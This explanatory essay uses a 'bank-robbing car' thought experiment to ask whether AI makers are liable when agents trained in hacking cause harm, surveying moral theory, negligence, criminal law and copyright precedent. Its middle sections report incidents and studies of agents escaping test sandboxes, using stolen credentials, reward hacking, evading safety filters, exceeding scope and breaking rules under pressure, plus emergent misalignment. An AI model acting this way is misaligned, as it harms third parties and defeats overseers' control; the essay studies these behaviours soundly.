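# Whether a maker is responsible when a system it trained in a harmful skill does harm in ordinary use

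## The bank-robbing car and the question it raises

Responsibility for harm done by artificial intelligence is a topic in moral philosophy, civil law and criminal law. It concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each step. A person sets the goal, the agent picks the steps, and one of those steps may injure somebody. Three parties matter in most disputes about agents. The maker (or developer) is the company that trains the system and puts it into use or on the market. The user gives the system an instruction. The third party neither made nor used the system but is harmed by it.

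Some makers deliberately train agents in skills that are illegal to use on an unwilling target, chiefly breaking into computers. Companies pay security testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, so an agent that attacks well has legitimate customers. The agent learns in a training environment, or gym, a simulated setting where it tries a task repeatedly and earns a reward for success. Suppose the maker then sells the agent, a user gives it an ordinary chore, and it breaks into a stranger's computer while doing the chore. Is the maker responsible?

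### The thought experiment

In August 2026, people in an online discussion were arguing over who, if anyone, should be prosecuted after AI agents broke into computer systems. One commenter made the usual argument about tools, that when a robber flees a bank by car, neither the carmaker nor the dealer is to blame. Another replied with a hypothetical carmaker that builds a "BankRobberGym" and carefully trains a car to rob simulated banks on its own, because the company thinks someone will pay to use the car for lawful tests of bank security. A driver then says "I need some cash - take me to the bank", and the car robs the bank. The commenter thought it would be odd, to say the least, to call this carmaker the maker of a tool with legitimate uses.

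(The commenter also claimed that training a model to build attacks autonomously has no valid purpose at all, and someone else asked whether the organisers of human hacking competitions should then answer for their contestants. The car story does not depend on either point.)

The commenter stipulates five facts in the story. The maker trained the car to rob deliberately, not as a by-product of teaching it to drive. It sincerely hoped to sell security tests and wanted no real robbery. The driver's instruction was innocent, because a person who needs cash and asks for the bank wants to make a withdrawal. The result was predictable, which the commenter deliberately specified. The victim was an outside bank that had not bought the car, hired a tester or agreed to any risk.

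Of these, only the sincere reason helps the maker. The predictability probably hurts it most, and a real company would contest that hardest, since a claimant would have to prove what the story can simply assume. The story also leaves out whether the company trained the car to refuse outside a test, whether it warned buyers, and whether the car robs a bank on every such trip or on one in a hundred thousand. A court would ask about these early on. On the plainest reading, the company took no precautions and the robbery was no freak event, but a defence lawyer would start with these gaps.

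### Five versions of the car

Changing the facts a little at a time makes it easier to see which ones affect whether the maker is responsible. Five named versions of the case cover most of what people disagree about.

| Name | What the maker trained it to do | Who uses it, and for what | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getaway car | Drive | A robber, to flee | The robber robs the bank; the car only drives |
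| Tester's car | Rob simulated banks | Hired testers only, on banks that have agreed | The car robs banks that asked for the test |
| Robber car | Rob simulated banks | Any buyer, for ordinary errands | The car robs a real bank when the driver asks for cash |
| Surprise car | Drive | Any buyer, for ordinary errands | The car robs a real bank when the driver asks for cash |
| Escaped car | Rob simulated banks | Nobody yet; the maker is still testing it | The car leaves the test site and robs a real bank |

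The robber car is the original story. The surprise car involves the same bank, instruction and loss, so if the maker of the robber car deserves more blame, the training must be the reason. Another commenter in effect preferred the surprise car, objecting that the usual worry is a product that goes wrong when someone uses it in good faith, and gave Toyota's unintended-acceleration cases as the model. The tester's car is the same machine as the robber car but has different customers, which draws attention to the decision to sell the robber car to everybody. Unlike the robber car case, the getaway car case has a guilty human between the maker and the bank.

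The escaped car has already happened, with computers in place of banks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had asked its models to solve a hacking challenge before release. The models inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers. They broke out of their walled test environment and used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, counted three disclosures of agents exceeding their authorised scope between 21 July and 4 August 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The firm warned against lumping them together, because the causes seem to have differed. But according to public accounts, all three happened in evaluations, with weaker safeguards or looser conditions than customers normally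 get, and not in ordinary commercial deployment. Though alarming, they are therefore poor evidence about the robber car.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about these cars may disagree less than they think, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning that it was his job. He claimed that winter storms were responsible for the wreck. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was also morally responsible. *Hart on Responsibility*, a critical study, lists the four kinds of responsibility Hart distinguished: role, causal, liability and capacity. Capacity refers to the mental abilities a person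 needs before anyone can hold them to account. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing how often writers on the subject confused these meanings, both when arguing with each other and sometimes in their own reasoning, and complains that many later writers continued to do so.

The four senses of responsibility that are useful for the cars are causal, moral, civil and criminal. (Role-responsibility comes back below as the "duty" in a civil claim.) *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), in a discussion of military AI, summarises a rough test for telling such senses apart from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. Causal responsibility concerns what made the event happen, moral responsibility concerns who must answer for it, and legal responsibility concerns who is or will be liable. Legal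 responsibility is divided here into civil and criminal because the two kinds of court apply different tests.

Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count an actor as causally responsible if its contribution was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The actor need not be the main cause. The maker of the bank-robbing car meets this test, as does the driver who asked for cash and perhaps whoever designed the bank's doors. The other three senses of responsibility all require causation, but causation alone is not enough to establish any of them.

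Moral responsibility adds two conditions, according to Porter and colleagues. The actor must have been able to choose otherwise (control) and must have been in a position to foresee the consequences (knowledge). The event is then the actor's own, and it is fair to expect the actor to explain it. To be blamed, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect people owe one another. The driver of the robber car doesn't meet the knowledge condition, at least if nobody mentioned the gym. The maker of the surprise car had control over whether to sell it, but may have had no reason to expect a robbery. The maker of the robber car meets both conditions by stipulation, so the only remaining question is whether selling the car fell short of a decent standard.

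Civil liability is a duty to compensate the person harmed. The most general route to it is negligence, which requires that the maker owed the bank a duty of care, breached it by doing less than a reasonable company would, and so caused damage of the kind the duty covers. A maker can owe this duty even to people who never dealt with it. The Law Commission recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, and its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) cites the classic case of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which the producer, not the retailer, was responsible. To prove causation, the claimant must show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's conduct and was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of it.

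Each element can sink a claim on its own. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot that passed an enormous number of safety tests and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant. The injury counts as foreseeable, since a machine that moves around a home might always hurt a child somehow. Its makers could still win, because if they took every reasonable precaution they breached no duty. The makers of the surprise car would hope to be in that position. For the robber car, breach looks like the easy part of the bank's case: it is hard to see a company as reasonably careful when it trains a car to rob banks and sells it, without safeguards, for running errands. (Some civil claims do without breach altogether. They belong to strict liability, a duty to pay even when all reasonable care was taken.)

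Criminal liability exposes the maker to punishment, and the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that nearly every crime requires a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable mental state (*mens rea*), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. It distinguishes primary liability, for committing the crime oneself, from secondary liability, for helping or conspiring with someone who does. Secondary liability fits the robber car badly. It generally requires the accused to act with the purpose of making the crime succeed, and the maker had no criminal to help, because the driver committed no crime and the car cannot commit one.

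That leaves primary liability, which requires a person or a company to have the mental state. The Law Commission gives the example of a firm whose AI system handles all its messages to investors and learns that false statements sell better. The relevant English offence requires a false statement made by someone who knows it is false or is reckless about whether it is. The system's own knowledge doesn't count, so if nobody at the firm read the messages, a prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge and would have to argue instead that the firm was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. The carmaker's sincere reason would do little to help it against a negligence claim, which depends on how careful it was, but could defeat a charge that requires a wish to see a bank robbed. One can therefore consistently hold that the maker of the robber car should pay for the robbery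 without being guilty of it.

### Why the car is not the defendant

Legally, the car did not rob the bank, even though we would say so in ordinary speech. Only a legal person can commit a crime or owe compensation. Humans and companies are legal persons, but according to Porter and colleagues no legal system treats an AI system as one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, started from the same premise in its statement on AI harms of 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement concludes that English private law can generally deal with such harms without a new regime, by allocating responsibility among people and companies. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as such, in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. In England, then, the bank would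 need to base its claim against the carmaker on the company's own carelessness or on a defective product, not on wrongdoing by the car.

After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline tried to avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity. According to Just Security, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

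The European Parliament once floated a legal status of "E-person" for robots, but the European Commission did not include it in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend considers whether a robot could at least be a criminal, as a company can. He thinks the analogy fails for today's machines. A company acts through its managers, who can respond to the threat of a fine, compensate victims and change how the business runs. A robot can do none of this, nor can it feel a punishment and connect it with what it did. He thinks the best opposing argument comes from the legal scholars Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, who hold that guilt depends more on social practice than on free will. On their view, a robot could be guilty once people came to expect it to obey norms as they expect each other to. Weigend concedes that nobody can disprove this as a forecast, but people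 do not treat cars this way now.

The Law Commission also raises the "potentially radical" option of legal personality, but doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that one reason in favour is that it might fill gaps where nobody else is liable. But the law would also need some way to sanction an AI system that committed an offence. A car with no money of its own also cannot repay a bank, so someone would have to fund or insure it, most obviously the company that built it.

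A 2016 Michigan law treats an automated driving system as the driver when deciding whether a vehicle has complied with traffic law. But one legal commentator whom Weigend cites reads the provision as a reason to hold the manufacturer liable when a hardware or software fault causes the offence.

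## What training on a harmful task puts into a system

The commenter stipulated that the robber car would predictably rob a bank. Whether it would is partly an engineering question, which depends on what the training changes in the car and how much of that change persists outside the gym.

### How the car learns to rob

Developers often teach agents a skill by reinforcement learning. A program scores the system's attempts at a task, and an algorithm then alters the system so that it does more of whatever scored well. In BankRobberGym the cycle would run roughly like this:

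1. The car receives an instruction and a simulated bank, and tries something. Early attempts are close to random and mostly fail.
2. A scoring program, the grader, checks the result and issues a reward, say one point if the car leaves with cash and nothing otherwise.
3. The algorithm nudges the car's internal settings so that the steps in the winning attempts become a little more likely, and the steps in the losing ones a little less.
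4. The car tries another bank, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

If 2 attempts in 100 get cash at the start, the first adjustment might raise that to 3 in 100. That gives the next round more successes to build on, and eventually the car empties almost every bank in the simulation. Nobody wrote down how to rob a bank or when to do it.

The reward counts cash and leaves out the bank's consent. In this gym it could hardly do otherwise, because every simulated bank is there to be robbed. Consent never differs between a winning attempt and a losing one, so no adjustment can make the car sensitive to it. (The maker could add banks that haven't agreed to a test and subtract points for robbing those.)

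*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the general danger with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term specification gaming for a model that learns to satisfy the letter of its training but not the spirit. The robber car is a slightly different case, since inside the gym it does what its designers wanted. A closer example, from OpenAI's alignment blog, is a system for reading X-rays that learned to recognise which hospital took the picture instead of the signs of disease. Both methods gave the same results on the training images. Likewise, "rob banks that have hired us" and "get cash out of banks" earn identical scores in the gym, so the designers can't tell from the scores which one the car has learned.

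The wording of the gym's instructions also matters, perhaps more than anything else about the gym, but the story doesn't include it. If the instructions were "test this bank's security", the driver is asking for something different, and the car may well rely on whatever it learned elsewhere about making withdrawals. If they were "get some cash from the bank", the driver's request repeats them almost word for word.

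### Having the skill and using it

A system's capability is what it can do if it tries. Its disposition is what it tends to do in given circumstances, and a trigger is the feature of those circumstances that sets the behaviour off. Training on a harmful task gives the system the capability to do harm. Saying that it will predictably do harm in ordinary use is a strong claim about its disposition, because the only trigger is an everyday request.

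In May 2026, Wang, Schiller and colleagues' *ExploitGym* measured how well AI agents could carry out computer break-ins. Its 898 tasks were built from flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. An agent had two hours to turn each flaw into a working attack on an isolated copy of the program. An attempt counted only if the agent used the assigned flaw to retrieve a secret that should have been out of reach. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers re-ran the successful attacks with standard defences switched on, 45 and 21 still worked, respectively.

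The agents often got in through a flaw other than the one they were assigned. GPT-5.5 reached the secret 210 times, 90 of them this way. Every task explicitly told the agents to attack, so the results establish their skill but don't measure how they behave in ordinary use.

A system can also have a skill and not use it. In refusal training, the developer rewards the system for declining certain requests, which changes its disposition. A filter is a separate program that checks requests and outputs and blocks the forbidden ones. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the filters off, under programmes for approved security research, so only trained refusals remained, and GPT-5.4 declined only 36 times. With OpenAI's default filters back on, 88.2% of GPT-5.5's attempts were stopped before it used any tool, and the rest never got past initial exploration. So a maker can sell a car that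 has the skill to rob banks, along with a filter that almost always stops it from doing so. The filter would have to monitor the car's actions, though, because nothing the driver says would reveal the robbery.

Despite its name, ExploitGym is used as a test in this study. The researchers scored the models' attempts but didn't adjust the models afterward, as training would. Adding that step wouldn't be hard, since the secret provides an automatic score. Developers have disclosed a fair amount about testing. Anthropic describes, in an assessment of its own security incidents, break-in evaluations that it regularly runs before release with the usual safeguards off.

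They have disclosed less about training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, flagged over 10% of them for defects, and later paused the "higher-risk" ones for several weeks. The paper doesn't specify whether any of the environments reward breaking into computers, so it isn't enough on its own to show that Anthropic did what the carmaker did.

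### When the lawful route fails

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to measure disposition separately from capability. They gave twelve models a job and two dummy tools for doing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time and told the model that the error wasn't its fault. Then they sent up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, about deadlines or money, for example. With 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure, there were 5,874 tests. The score is the share of tests in which the model used the harmful tool at any point.

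In the car analogy, the cash machine is out of order, the dashboard has a button marked "rob" with a notice never to press it, and the passenger's boss keeps calling.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
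| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these figures, because when Sehwag and colleagues asked whether the scenario allowed the harmful tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. The last column is perhaps the most troubling, since only the tool's name changed and the warning about its consequences remained. General ability predicted very little, with a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's score here and its rating on a popular chatbot leaderboard.

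The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The rigged tool also made misbehaving the only way to finish the job, which isn't true of most withdrawals. A bigger limitation for the robber car is that Sehwag and colleagues didn't train any model to misuse the tools, so their results can't show what training in a gym adds. They do show that an innocent assignment can end in a forbidden act when the lawful route fails, as it does when a driver's card is declined.

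*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models in a realistic job, as purchasing chatbots whose instructions included environmental regulations. The chatbots frequently broke those regulations when doing so saved money or when they came under social pressure. Stating the penalty could make compliance worse by turning a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation. Nobody had trained the models to break rules, so the paper is evidence about harm a maker didn't train for rather than about harmful training spreading to ordinary use.

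### Training on cheating

Anthropic ran something closer to BankRobberGym in 2026. Anthropic says its researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments known to let a model collect the reward by cheating instead of doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking. According to MINT Research, a digest of AI research, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic started from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and left out the safety training and monitoring that the company's production models get. Anthropic describes the resulting set-up as plausible but pessimistic. By the end, the model was cheating in 40% of episodes.

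The researchers then tested the model in simulations, where a second model made up the result of every action, so no real systems were at risk. In one simulation, based on the Hugging Face incident, the model escaped its test environment in 11% of runs and attacked simulated company systems in 8%. The attack rate rose to 76% when the model found notes in which an earlier agent had considered a malicious upload and rejected it on ethical grounds. Three of Anthropic's regular models launched no attacks in any version of this scenario. In another simulation, based on the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the cheating model went beyond its permitted scope in 36% of runs, compared with 10% for Claude Mythos 5.

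Training that rewarded cheating at tasks produced a model that would carry out long attacks. The simulated break-ins don't show whether this behavior spread to ordinary instructions, because they began as hacking exercises. Two other results from the MINT Research account are better evidence. When the grader's script was in view, the model complied with harmful requests, such as help in planning an attack, in 29% of trials, compared with 0.7% for the version before training. In another test, the assignment was a mathematical proof and a safety filter blocked the model from cheating. The model tried to get round the filter in 38% of runs.

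Writing a proof is an innocent task, so the 38% supports the commenter. But a score to win seems to have triggered the behavior in both results, and a driver who wants cash doesn't give the car a score to win. The cheating model scored about the same as its predecessor on standard automated audits. That fits a disposition that stays hidden until something like a grader is present, and a maker that relies on audits to clear its car for sale could miss it.

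### From one bad habit to many

The best evidence that narrow harmful training can affect ordinary conversation comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one harmful task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after discovering it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes that the users in the examples hadn't asked for (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to people who weren't asking about programming. Its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, advocating human eradication, and suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

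That last answer is uncomfortably close to the driver's request. The original experiment trained the system to imitate examples, but other researchers have since produced the same effect with reinforcement learning.

Later work makes the spread look much less uniform. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw it most clearly in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model. In November 2026 Domingues and colleagues compared eight models with downloadable weights, fine-tuning each on thirteen datasets and testing for eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before the training and *r′* after it, their measure of the shift is

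(*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

so a model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Zero means no change and 1 is the worst possible result. The average shift ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Similar training with harmless answers produced almost no shift.

Both ends of that range are a little suspect. The Ministral model also lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The fine-tuning method may not have reached enough of the Qwen model's unusual architecture to change it much. Each result also rests on a single training run. The insecure-code data had surprisingly little effect. Models trained on it averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions most researchers have used since the first report, although discriminatory answers increased on the wider test.

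Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are even more sceptical. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

On this evidence, harmful behaviour does spread to unrelated requests, but the extent varies so much between models that a carmaker couldn't predict its own car's behaviour from someone else's experiment. The tests also mostly score written answers, such as a chatbot recommending robbery, whereas the car story depends on a system going from saying harmful things to doing them.

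### What keeps the skill confined

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that a maker can train a system in a harmful skill without causing much broader misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when they trained on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Only the situation around the code changed, since a student who asks for flawed code and gets it hasn't been wronged.

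Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes a similar finding by Anthropic about cheating. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on real coding environments. When it learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. When the training presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but didn't develop the other behaviors.

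A training environment in which the car is told "this bank has hired you to test it" looks more like the security-course version of the insecure-code experiment than the original. The maker's legitimate purpose could therefore do some practical good, provided the maker states it in the training and not only in a business plan. This probably helps most against broad malice, and it does less about a car that has learned to rob banks as a matter of course.

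Other remedies change the training itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that seems to underlie the broad misbehaviour and was present in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but editing the model afterwards did not remove the disposition to misbehave. A later remedy did work on Anthropic's cheating model, at least on the surface. According to MINT Research, further safety training reduced the measured rates of cyberattacks, harmful answers and tampering with rewards to zero.

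The researchers warned that those zeros don't prove the reward-seeking was gone. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies only hid the problem, so that models passed standard tests but misbehaved again when a particular context appeared. When Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length, the apparently rapid recovery of misaligned models mostly disappeared.

Whether a system considers permission also seems to vary between models. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, its models attacked real systems during hacking exercises after being wrongly told they had no internet access. The researchers later re-ran parts of the records with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so something in its training had taught it about consent. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite strong hints that the target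 was real and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### How far "predictably" is warranted

None of these experiments trains a system to break in and then gives it ordinary tasks, so the central claim in the story remains an extrapolation. The closest results give it mixed support. The effects of harmful training can spread well beyond its subject, and models given innocent tasks sometimes break explicit rules. But the high rates come from experiments designed to provoke misbehavior, with a rigged tool, a visible grader or an exercise with no permitted solution.

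Anthropic believes that the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four it had reported. However, those transcripts came largely from red-teaming, evaluations and training, so they are a poor sample of what customers ask for. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Safety training therefore seems to reduce the behaviour but has not eliminated it.

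It seems that a maker who trains cars to rob banks, never teaches them about consent and adds no safeguards should expect some of them to rob somebody during an errand, particularly when the ordinary withdrawal fails or the driver's words resemble the gym's instructions. The harm is predictable only in this sense, because the evidence doesn't support predicting that a particular car will rob a particular bank on a particular trip. The rate per trip could be tiny, but at one robbery in a hundred thousand trips, a fleet that makes a million trips to the bank each day would still commit about ten robberies daily.

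## Design, misuse and tools with lawful uses

A carmaker whose fleet commits ten robberies a day might still reply that it only makes cars, and that the maker of a useful thing isn't responsible for every bad use of it. That reply is very hard to reject when a robber uses the car to get away. Whether it also applies when the car itself commits the robbery depends first on what counts as misuse.

### Intended use and misuse

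A product's intended use is the use its maker designed and sells it for. Misuse is use for another purpose or in another way. A misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable maker would have expected it. Carmakers know that a few customers will use their cars to flee crimes, so a robber's use of a getaway car is a foreseeable misuse. If a thief discovered that the radio signal from a car's key opened one bank's vault, the first theft using the key would be an unforeseeable misuse. Once newspapers had reported the trick, later thefts would be foreseeable, even though the car had not changed.

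The tester's car is intended to rob banks that have agreed to it. The drivers of the robber car and the surprise car ask to go to the bank, which is an ordinary use of a car whatever happens afterwards. The escaped car has no customer, so if anyone is using it, it is the maker, for its own tests.

The driver of the robber car did not misuse it. Misuse is something a person does with a product, and this driver only asked for a lift and some cash. The maker would probably object that it never intended anyone to use the robbing skill on a bank that hadn't agreed to a test, but nobody chose to use it that way. If every unintended result were a misuse, a person who boiled water in a kettle that exploded would be at fault for the explosion. The maker could print a warning in the manual against mentioning cash and banks together, but a company that sells a car for errands can't plausibly call one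 of the most common errands a misuse.

### The tool-maker's defence

Written out in full, the carmaker's reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The product has substantial lawful uses.
2. The maker did not promote the unlawful use.
3. A person chose the unlawful use.
4. So the maker is not responsible for the harm.

The getaway car satisfies all three premises. The exploding kettle shows why the last premise is needed. Kettles have many lawful uses and nobody advertises the explosions, but neither fact excuses the manufacturer when a kettle explodes and burns someone.

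The robber car has lawful uses. It drives people to work, and banks can lawfully use even its unusual skill to test their security.

The premise about promotion also seems to be true, though less clearly. The maker never advertised robbery to anyone. It did reward the car many thousands of times for robbing banks, which one could call encouragement, but this premise is meant to cover sellers who recruit wrongdoers, and the maker recruited nobody. Training the car is part of designing it, so if the training was wrong, the complaint is that the company built a dangerous product, not that it invited customers to commit crimes.

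The premise that a person chose the robbery is false. The driver chose to get some cash, and the maker chose to run the gym but not to rob this bank. In ordinary speech, the car did choose the robbery, since it picked the steps. Could the maker rely on the car's choice as it would on a robber's?

A robber's choice to use a car for a crime protects the carmaker because the robber had his own reasons, could have stayed at home and can stand trial. None of this is true of a car that acts on tendencies its maker's training gave it, so the same defence doesn't seem to cover its maker. In the August discussion, someone who was asked about the organisers of hacking competitions drew a similar distinction between helping another person, who has free will, and enabling an automated tool. Someone else doubted that this favoured the organisers, since teaching a person to shoot seems, if anything, more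 ethically loaded than manufacturing a gun. Both comparisons are awkward for the carmaker, which built the car and then taught it.

Suppose instead that the driver has read about BankRobberGym and says "I need some cash, take me to the bank" in the hope of a robbery. A person has now chosen the unlawful use, so the maker gets its defence back, even though it trained and sold the same car and the bank lost the same money. The defence therefore depends on a fact about the customer that the maker had no part in. It is mostly an argument that somebody else is to blame, and we learn little from it about how well the maker behaved.

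For the same reason, losing the defence doesn't make a maker responsible. The maker of the surprise car loses it too, but can still argue that it was careful.

### The defence in copyright law

American copyright law contains a well-developed version of this defence. It grew out of contributory infringement cases, in which a copyright owner sues a company for helping other people to copy. In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a company had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film to distributors, who arranged for theatres to show it. The company was liable because it had made the film especially for that use and advertised it for that use.

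The defence got its best-known form in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some owners were taping their programmes off the air. Most owners taped programmes to watch once at a more convenient time, which the Court held to be lawful. Many broadcasters didn't mind the taping, and the two studios together held well under 10% of the market. The Court ruled that selling a recorder doesn't make the seller a contributory infringer if the machine is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It borrowed this rule from patent law, under which a company may sell an ordinary article of commerce even though some buyers will use it to infringe a patent.

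The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, and that Justice O'Connor then changed sides. He also points out that the opinion words its test in three different ways in three consecutive sentences. Under one version, the maker is protected if people widely use the product for legitimate purposes, while under another it is enough that they could. This difference may matter for a bank-robbing skill, though it didn't for the Betamax.

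Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that people used to copy files directly from one another's computers, and 90% of the works available on one of the networks were under copyright. The lower courts excused both companies under the Betamax rule because the software had some lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the rule only stops courts from inferring a bad purpose from the design or sale of a product with lawful uses. A company is not liable merely for knowing that some customers will infringe. But if other evidence shows that it distributed its product with the object of promoting infringement, which lawyers call inducement, it is liable for the infringement that follows.

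The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court. Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files, though that alone would not have been enough evidence. And both made their money from advertising, so they earned more when people copied more.

The maker of the robber car does fairly well on this evidence test. On the plainest reading of the story, it probably has no filter, but it didn't try to attract bank robbers and it earns nothing from the robberies. A lawyer for the bank might argue that *Grokster* counts instructing people how to infringe as inducement, and that a gym consists entirely of instruction. However, the maker was instructing a car, and its object was to sell lawful tests.

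The most recent case favors companies even more. Record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. According to Ochoa, over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but upheld the finding that Cox was a contributory infringer. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that finding in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

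Writing for seven justices on 25 March, Justice Thomas held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored to" infringement. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that the patent statute has two parallel routes to liability. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) they thought the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability". They would have allowed other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

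### Why the copying cases fit only in part

An AI company in the carmaker's position would want to quote *Cox*. Ronald Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine lawyers using the decision in disputes about "errant AI actors" that nobody intentionally designed to stray. That description fits the surprise car best. It fits the robber car only loosely, because the maker deliberately designed it to rob, though not to rob strangers.

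A bigger obstacle is that these cases all concern liability for someone else's wrong. Betamax owners, Grokster users and Cox subscribers did the copying, and the courts had to decide whether the company that supplied them was also liable. The robber car has no guilty driver, which is also why secondary liability in criminal law fits it badly. The bank would therefore sue over the maker's own conduct, and a rule that limits liability for helping wrongdoers doesn't obviously limit that claim.

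The reason behind the Betamax rule is also partly peculiar to copyright and patents, which are limited monopolies granted by statute. If the studios had won, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned, they would have gained control over the sale of video recorders, which their copyrights didn't cover. People who taped children's programmes with the broadcaster's permission would have suffered. A bank that sues over a robbery has no monopoly to extend and only wants its money back. Part of the Court's concern still applies, because large enough damages could drive a useful car off the market, and the Court wrote in *Grokster* of leaving "breathing room for innovation". But that is a reason to be careful about liability for any product, including a kettle.

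The majority in *Cox* was also reluctant to extend liability because the Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the majority didn't want to go beyond the Court's precedents. Negligence is different because judges developed it themselves over centuries. In *Grokster*, the Court said the Betamax decision was never meant to rule out fault-based liability under the common law (judge-made law). The defence also varies within intellectual property. Ochoa cites a 1982 trademark case under which a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "has reason to know" is infringing, and he expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that standard.

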